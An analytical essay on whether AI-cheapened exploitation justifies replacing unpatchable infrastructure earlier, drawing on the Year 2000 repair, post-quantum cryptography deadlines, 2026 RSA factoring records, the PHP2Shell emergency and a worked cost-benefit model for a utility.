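| US federal government | $8.34 billion | The White House budget office |
| US government and business | About $100 billion | The US Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC, a market research firm |
| United States | $150 billion to $225 billion | Gartner, a technology consultancy |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
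| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| Australia | A$12 billion | An official estimate, which Quiggin thought too high |

The highest estimate of what the Year 2000 repair cost the US is more than twice the lowest. Even an accurate total would overstate the extra cost, because some organisations bought new systems a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. The US Postal Service, for instance, completely renovated its information systems. Any programme to replace old controllers would have the same problem, since utilities would have replaced many of them eventually anyway.

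### Whether the money was wasted

Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues that most of the spending was wasted. Italy and other countries that had done little got through the date change about as well as the United States, and so did small businesses and schools that had made no repairs. He thinks most owners should have repaired in advance only the few systems that had to run without interruption, and fixed other faults as they appeared, an approach he calls "fix on failure".

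Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during that year, as companies began accounting periods that ran into 2000, so about twice as many should have followed. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. But many owners had already spent years on repairs, which may partly explain the lack of failures. His calculation is a better argument for stopping further work in 1999 than for never having started.

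The Senate committee considered the spending justified. It collected hundreds of reports of faults, though it could not verify every report or confirm the cause of every fault. Seven of the eight dispatch servers used by the Navajo Nation police failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. A US intelligence satellite system also failed. The committee thought many more faults had gone unreported. On an official international website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

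In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Year 2000 faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Both sides can use this finding, because the faults were therefore common, but companies could usually fix them quickly after they appeared.

The committee gave several reasons why countries that started late did well. These countries could use American tools and experience, and multinational companies had repaired their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers. Many countries also did more work in the last two months than outsiders realised. Some infrastructure operators switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty. Quiggin replied that borrowed experience could not explain much if the job really required checking vast numbers of individual devices, and that if it did explain the results, Australia should have waited and borrowed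 it too. That is a fair point for a single country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to develop the tools first.

The comparison between countries is good evidence that much of the extra work on ordinary systems achieved little. It is much weaker evidence about critical systems, because Italy repaired those too. It also can't show what would have happened if nobody had acted, since repaired software spread across borders. A firmer answer would have required records of the faults that programmers removed and an estimate of the harm each would have caused. Australia's official report on the programme was 17 pages long and included no cost-benefit analysis. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

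He blames much of the excess on incentives. A manager who repaired everything could credit the repairs when nothing failed, while one who waited risked blame and a lawsuit over any breakdown. The law limiting lawsuits came less than six months before the deadline, too late to change most plans. Today's owners of old equipment often have an incentive to repair too little, because much of the harm from an attack falls on other people.

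### What carries over to unpatchable equipment

The Year 2000 problem was easier to govern than unpatchable flaws in several ways.

| | Year 2000 | Unpatchable infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Fixed by the calendar | Set by governments or companies, which can move it |
| Fault | Known years in advance | Many different flaws, some of them undiscovered |
| Cause of failure | Ordinary use after a certain date | An attacker, who chooses the time and target |
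| Main repair | Editing code | New equipment or a new shared standard |

Nobody could move the Year 2000 deadline, which helped managers get budgets approved. Mobile operators, by contrast, can postpone a 2G shutdown, and a government that requires owners to retire old systems can extend the deadline when they fall behind. Extensions are sometimes sensible, but owners who expect one have less reason to finish on time.

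Waiting for a failure is much riskier when there is an adversary. Fixing on failure can work against a simple attack on one town, as it did in Braham. But an attacker can hit many plants on the same night, when there are too few technicians to repair them all, and can return after the repair. Unlike the two-digit year flaw, an attacker can also target the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

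Sharing information is also more dangerous than it was for the Year 2000 repair, because a utility that publishes a list of its unpatchable controllers gives criminals useful information, while a company that admitted to a Year 2000 fault did not. A modern version of the 1998 law would have to keep such reports confidential as well as protect the companies that make them. Regulators could still publish overall progress, such as the share of utilities that have disconnected their controllers from the internet.

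The largest difference is that owners never had to replace unrepairable equipment on the scale many had feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines to fail, but tests late in 1999 pointed to 0.001%. *The New York Review of Books* put the number of such chips at about 50 billion, so the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000. Quiggin says that few of these machines needed the correct date. Because the failure rate was so low, the Year 2000 programme provides little evidence about how quickly a country can replace millions of unrepairable devices.

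The organisational methods transfer better because they don't require a fixed date or a repair that fits every machine. Owners of old controllers also need an inventory, a way to put critical systems first, regular progress reports to someone outside the organisation, and practice in manual operation.

### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. It also lets a manufacturer sign a software update so that a device can check who made it. RSA, a common method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a larger one. It is easy to factor 3,233 into 61 × 53, but nobody can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number with an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it, because quantum computers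 use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster.

Today's quantum computers are too small to break current encryption. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect a large enough one, possibly as soon as the 2030s, though estimates vary widely. The deadline for protecting secret data is earlier, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records over the internet in 2026 and wants them to stay private until 2056. If a suitable quantum computer arrives in 2036, an eavesdropper who kept a copy could read the records for the last 20 of those years.

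The US government has set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. A 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031, so some requirements may fall due later than others. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Google has set a 2029 deadline for its own systems, but none of these deadlines applies to a city's water plant.

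Federal agencies must migrate to quantum-proof encryption in phases and send their plans to the White House budget office (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). They seem to have started slowly. GAO found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. They lacked experts, ways to list their cryptography and estimate costs, and plans for testing. GAO published this finding in October 2026, but it comes from a restricted report completed in September 2025, before the deadline moved, so some agencies may have improved since. A shortage of inventories was also a problem in 1997.

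Progress also varies with what the cryptography is used for. According to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, the research organisation MITRE found that manufacturers were already shipping products with post-quantum key exchange, but signatures lagged behind. Signatures matter a great deal for old industrial equipment. If a controller accepts only updates signed with its maker's RSA key, and that key is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, anyone able to forge the signature could install their own program, and the owner could not switch the controller to a new signature method.

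Some old hardware can switch to post-quantum encryption. In November 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the US government, was running it on employees' existing identity cards, according to *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (Johnson, 2026). This is encouraging because the cards have little computing power, but their issuer can replace them far more easily than a plant can replace its controllers.

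### The factoring records of September 2026

Researchers test RSA by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The largest number factored by 2020 was 829 bits long, and that record stood until September 2026. That month, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used its Devin agent to factor an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the processors that also train AI models. AI therefore saved skilled programming work but did not find a faster mathematical method.

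The second record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports, which is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running for the whole period. Most current RSA keys are at least 2,048 bits long. For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

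By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the September record, or 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 GPUs could finish in about a month if it could divide the work evenly. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as the record, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. The formula leaves out practical limits such as memory, but its results are consistent with Weis's warning that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

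The records therefore matter most to owners of old devices that cannot use longer keys. The government had already sent agencies their instructions in June, so the records did not cause the move to 2030.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

A more important discovery became public three months later, on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

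The companies did not say which methods were weak or how an attack would work. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and gave advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the two main families of public-key methods. US and British officials said there was no immediate threat to the public. But Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned, which suggests they take the weaknesses seriously.

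If the flaw is in the mathematics, no patch can make the old method safe. Everyone who uses it has to adopt a new standard, as with SS7 or the train brakes. Here, though, the standard already exists, and many computers can receive it as a software update. AI has therefore changed this migration more directly than it has changed attacks on Modbus, whose flaw was already public.

The new post-quantum standards may need replacing too. In November Anthropic had shared a new method of using a future quantum computer to attack the kind of mathematics behind two of the main ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that using the method against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Otto linked the NSA's announcement to this research, but Anthropic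 says the weaknesses behind the announcement are unrelated and do not affect the new standards.

The cryptographers advised organisations to continue migrating, use the highest level of security each application can support and design systems that can quickly change methods again. Old devices with little memory may not support the higher levels. The NSA's advice includes identifying equipment that cannot be patched, so that its owners can decide what to replace or protect first. A plant that buys a controller in 2027 could avoid adding to its unpatchable equipment by choosing one whose encryption and signature checks the maker can update.

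## Does cheaper exploitation make replacement more urgent?

A utility might accept a large bill for new equipment if waiting has become much more dangerous. Small Wars Journal's *AI and the Hydra Effect* (2025) argued that it has, because terrorists and criminals could now exploit outdated operational technology faster than defenders could respond. The full argument for replacing such equipment sooner has five steps:

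1. The cost of exploitation kept attackers from using many old flaws.
2. AI lowers that cost for people who are willing to attack.
3. Owners of unpatchable systems gain less from AI than attackers do.
4. Compensating controls will not make up the difference.
5. Replacing the equipment earlier therefore prevents more harm than it costs.

If any of the first four is wrong for a particular system, cheaper exploitation gives the owner little new reason to replace it sooner, though replacement may be worthwhile on other grounds.

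### Whether cost protected old equipment

The research firm Dialectica says poorly secured industrial equipment has survived because it is expensive to attack. An intruder in an ordinary company encounters perhaps half a dozen operating systems. Industrial equipment runs closer to 150,000, from Siemens, Rockwell and thousands of smaller makers, and an exploit for one usually doesn't work on another. Dialectica calls this protection an accident of industrial history.

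Sceptics think attackers seldom needed exploits for old flaws in legacy equipment. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, observes that attackers often disrupt industrial sites without touching a controller. According to Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026*, attackers consistently target the systems that connect and manage a plant, such as remote-access gateways, because these are easier to enter and give access to the equipment. Forescout, which warns that exploits are getting cheaper, accepts that attackers still have easier ways to achieve many of the same effects.

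Each view is right about some equipment. In SS7, the main barrier was getting a connection to the signalling network, and a company that leased one could try to locate phones without breaking into anything. A cheaper exploit might help someone break into an operator's computers and send messages from there, but leasing access has been simpler.

Basic Modbus doesn't fit the first step either, because an attacker needs no exploit to command a controller that obeys any sender. Controllers exposed to the internet escaped attack for years because nobody found them or nobody wanted to harm them. If the July 2026 attacks on US water systems came from Iran, the war probably explains their timing better than easier exploitation does. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that many such intrusions begin as an attempt "to score political points".

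Skill mattered much more for embedded devices, the small computers built into machines, when an attacker needed to run new code on them. Forescout's researchers used a flaw catalogued in 2021, and adapting the exploit to a second controller in 2026 still took an expert. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, though. Weekly Voice's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* reports a count of 1,145 flaws in devices that directly run machinery, all reachable over a network and rated low in complexity. That rating means an attack needs no unusual conditions, but it doesn't measure how long the exploit takes to write, so some of these flaws could still take a lot of work to exploit.

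### Whose costs AI lowers

The best-known official warning came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, on 1 May 2026. He told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers many hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly reported that he also expected a "forced correction" of technical debt, the shortcuts and postponed maintenance that build up in software.

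PostQuantum, a site whose author has worked on industrial systems, lists several very old flaws that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview discovered. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. Industrial firmware has generally had much less expert review than OpenBSD, so it probably contains more flaws of this kind.

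Whitehouse limited his warning to AI in the hands of "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals". If he is right, the same experts will do more, but the number of capable attackers may not grow much. The Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann is more worried about newcomers. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, she says abilities once largely limited to well-funded governments are now widely available. AI can read public technical drawings and process manuals, so she thinks a determined activist could learn how a plant's controls work. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about the least-measured part of an attack.

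For now, AI seems to help most with simple attacks. Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* reports Dragos's view that AI can quickly turn known techniques, such as trying default passwords, into attacks on exposed systems. If so, much of the added danger would fall on equipment that owners could protect by changing a password.

Even before AI, unskilled attackers could get help. The SANS Institute describes groups that specialise in breaking in through internet-facing systems and then hand the access to others. If break-ins become easier, more of this access could become available, which would help a criminal who wants to extort money from a factory but can't get into its network. The second step is therefore strongest for attackers who had a motive but lacked the skill.

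### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, supports the first two steps. Unlike a flaw in unpatchable equipment, it could be repaired by PHP's developers.

In 2024, while fixing a problem from a security audit, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper flaw in the language's memory management. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody found a way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, later called the delay "a structural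 failure".

Calif, which later found the Java flaw, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a working attack based on the same flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day. The foundation made the repair its top priority. It gave large web hosts advance access to the fix and planned to publish it on 22 October. Word leaked on the 20th, and the fix came out on the 21st, 71 days after Calif's report.

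In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) says he expected a wave of mass attacks, which didn't come. He attributes this to advance work with the hosts and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which had been in PHP for more than a decade. Amazon detected some exploitation before the fix was public, so a few skilled attackers had either found the flaws themselves or stolen the details. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attacks continued on a small scale.

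By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. As with the Year 2000 repair, the quiet outcome could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked. The timeline is firmer evidence, because the difficulty of exploiting the flaw had protected PHP for years and researchers using AI overcame it in less than two weeks.

It also suggests that a working exploit can end an argument about repairs. PHP's developers had worried about compatibility for two years, but they shipped a fix ten weeks after someone proved the danger. The committee responsible for US train brakes had also wanted proof, but even with it, tens of thousands of radio units would still have needed replacing.

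Installing the PHP fix was quick by comparison. The web host Reclaim Hosting updated all its shared and managed servers within a day, according to *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026). The official fix covered only version 8.2 and later, so the company also moved managed sites on older versions to 8.2.

Many other servers still had old versions a week later. *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) cites a ZoomEye scan that found about 2.65 million servers reporting PHP 7.4, which no longer receives official patches, and about 800,000 reporting 8.2. This comparison overstates the problem because the fix also covered three newer versions, and a version number doesn't show whether another supplier had patched the server. Some owners would have to rewrite old programs before upgrading, but their servers were not strictly unpatchable.

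### What AI offers owners who cannot patch

A water utility with an old controller could not have done what Reclaim Hosting did. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises companies in general to prepare for continuous patching, but its *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* explains that this is impossible where control servers still run Windows XP and controllers have firmware from 2009. Whitehouse made the same exception in his warning when he said that some technical debt is in out-of-support technology that "can't receive updates", according to Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming*.

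Of the industrial security advisories covered in a report described by Weekly Voice, 45% recommended a hardware upgrade, and 7.5% concerned end-of-life products that would not get a fix. These figures don't show what share of installed equipment needs replacing, because one advisory may concern a few dozen devices or a million.

The best objection to the third step is that patching other systems in a plant can protect a controller that can't be patched. If Dragos is right that attackers usually enter through remote-access gateways and similar systems, a patch for the gateway also protects the controller behind it. The gateway's maker is often still in business, so AI that helps it find and fix flaws also helps the controller's owner.

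That help depends on makers and owners keeping up. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Small utilities are slower still. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that attackers move as fast as an automated scan while utilities wait for "bureaucratic budget cycles".

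The third step is true of an unpatchable device on its own, but less true of a plant whose outer systems still receive patches. It is most true of equipment that has no outer systems to protect it. For example, a freight train's brake radio receives commands directly over the air, so patching other software faster doesn't protect it.

### Whether protections can keep up

Figures from Dragos suggest that many plants are poorly protected. The company found a weak division between office and industrial networks in 81% of its service reports, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. It estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began because plant staff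 noticed something odd, with no security alert.

Dragos sells monitoring, and its clients may have worse problems than most. More importantly, these figures describe missing protections, so they don't show that good ones fail. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance written in response to the new models, still calls effective security controls the best defence. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told SecureWorld that owners would never patch fast enough or stop every intrusion, and should design their networks so that an intruder can't get far.

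Many owners haven't followed years of advice to protect their old equipment, which is a fair objection to relying on protections instead of early replacement. But new equipment also needs someone to change its passwords, renew its certificates and install its updates. A modern controller with a factory password and a forgotten modem is hardly safer than the one it replaced. An owner who can't maintain a firewall needs help with maintenance at least as much as new hardware.

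AI will also weaken some protections more than others. Software that separates parts of a network makes intrusion harder, but tests show that AI models are getting much better at crossing such networks. A disconnected cable or a one-way link doesn't rely on the intruder being unskilled. The fourth step is therefore most convincing for operators that can't use either because they need two-way remote control, such as a water company with dozens of unstaffed pumping stations.

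### What a year's delay costs

The last step is a question of timing, since the owner will replace the equipment eventually. Bringing the purchase forward by a year is worthwhile if

*r* × *K* < *p* × *L* + *c*,

where *K* is the price of the new system, *r* the yearly cost of capital, *p* the yearly chance of a successful attack on the old system with its protections in place, *L* the loss from an attack and *c* the yearly cost of those protections.

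Suppose a utility with a 5% annual cost of capital can replace a vulnerable control system for $2 million. Buying the replacement a year early then costs $100,000. A successful attack would cause $10 million in losses, and the chance of one is 3% a year if the utility does nothing. Isolating the system costs $20,000 a year and cuts that chance to 0.5%.

The utility should isolate the system first, because this reduces the expected loss from $300,000 a year to $50,000. Replacing the system a year early would then save $70,000, made up of the remaining $50,000 loss and the $20,000 for isolation. This is less than the $100,000 cost of replacing early, so waiting is better.

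If AI triples both risks, to 9% without isolation and 1.5% with it, replacing a year early would save $170,000, made up of $150,000 in expected losses and $20,000 in isolation costs, so the utility should not wait. But if the utility bears only a fifth of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the utility would again be better off financially by waiting.

| Who is counting | Cost of replacing a year early | Saving at today's risk | Saving if AI triples the risk |
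|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $100,000 | $70,000 | $170,000 |
| An owner who bears a fifth of the loss | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

For society as a whole, early replacement becomes worthwhile once the risk to the isolated system passes 0.8%, a rise of just over half. For the owner alone, the risk would have to reach 4%, eight times its starting level. At the tripled risk, a government could make early replacement worthwhile for the owner with a grant of just over $50,000 for the year, or by lending the $2 million at slightly less than 2.5%.

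The amounts are invented, and the answer depends heavily on several assumptions:

- AI raises the risk to isolated equipment as much as the risk to exposed equipment. If it tripled only the risk to exposed equipment, isolation would be worth even more, and waiting would still be right.
- The new system removes the danger completely. If a 0.5% yearly risk remained, the $170,000 saving would fall to at most $120,000.
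- Buying early this time doesn't bring later purchases forward. If each system lasts 15 years and every later replacement also comes a year sooner, the cost of acting early rises from $100,000 to about $193,000. Waiting would then be better even at the tripled risk.
- The new system costs the same whenever the utility buys it, and installing it early causes no extra failures.

The value of early replacement depends on how much it improves on the old system after the owner has taken inexpensive precautions. At today's risk, a new system would save $300,000 a year over an exposed one, but isolating the old system achieves most of that saving for $20,000. A vendor could make early replacement look better by comparing it with doing nothing.

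For a real plant, *p* is the hardest number to obtain. Tests of AI models measure how often a model succeeds in a simulation, not how often somebody will attack a particular town's pumps. An owner can still calculate how high the risk would have to be to justify replacement, then judge whether that level is believable.

### When haste does damage

Emergencies produce mistakes even when a patch exists. PHP released its fix a day early, and Daniel Scherzer, one of the developers, published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep (PHP Architect, *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22*, 2026). A month later, the project had to patch seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Tiredness may have played no part in the error, since the developers had worked on the repair for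 weeks.

The response also interrupted services. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes websites going offline while their administrators dealt with the flaws, and several European governments disconnected servers. Going offline was a sensible precaution for websites, but a water plant can't stop for a day while engineers test an update.

A faulty update can do more damage than many attacks. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Replacing a whole system carries a similar risk. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready. Many couldn't use their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. TSB could compensate its customers afterwards, but the harm is harder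 to make up for when the failed system controls drinking water or a hospital's scanners.

In the utility example, replacing the system a year early at the tripled risk leaves a net gain of $70,000. If hurrying raises the chance of a $10 million failure during installation by one percentage point, it adds an expected cost of $100,000, which is more than the gain. A rush by many utilities could also raise prices; the telephone companies that replaced Huawei and ZTE equipment ran short of parts and workers. A 10% price increase would add $200,000 to the cost of one system.

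Owners who hurry may also buy the wrong equipment. A European plant that buys a controller just before December 2027 could miss out on the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum support period. A national programme that replaced thousands of different controllers with one popular model would remove the variety that Dialectica credits with protecting industry. A single new exploit could then work almost everywhere.

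Most of these dangers come from rushing the installation, and owners can start other work much earlier. Forescout advises them to rank equipment by how easily an attacker could reach it, how exploitable it is and what an attack would do to the plant, and to give less weight than before to the difficulty of writing an exploit. Owners can then design and test replacements for the highest-risk equipment while the old systems keep running. If that work and the installation will take three years, the relevant risk is the one expected in 2029 or 2030, when the new systems could take over.
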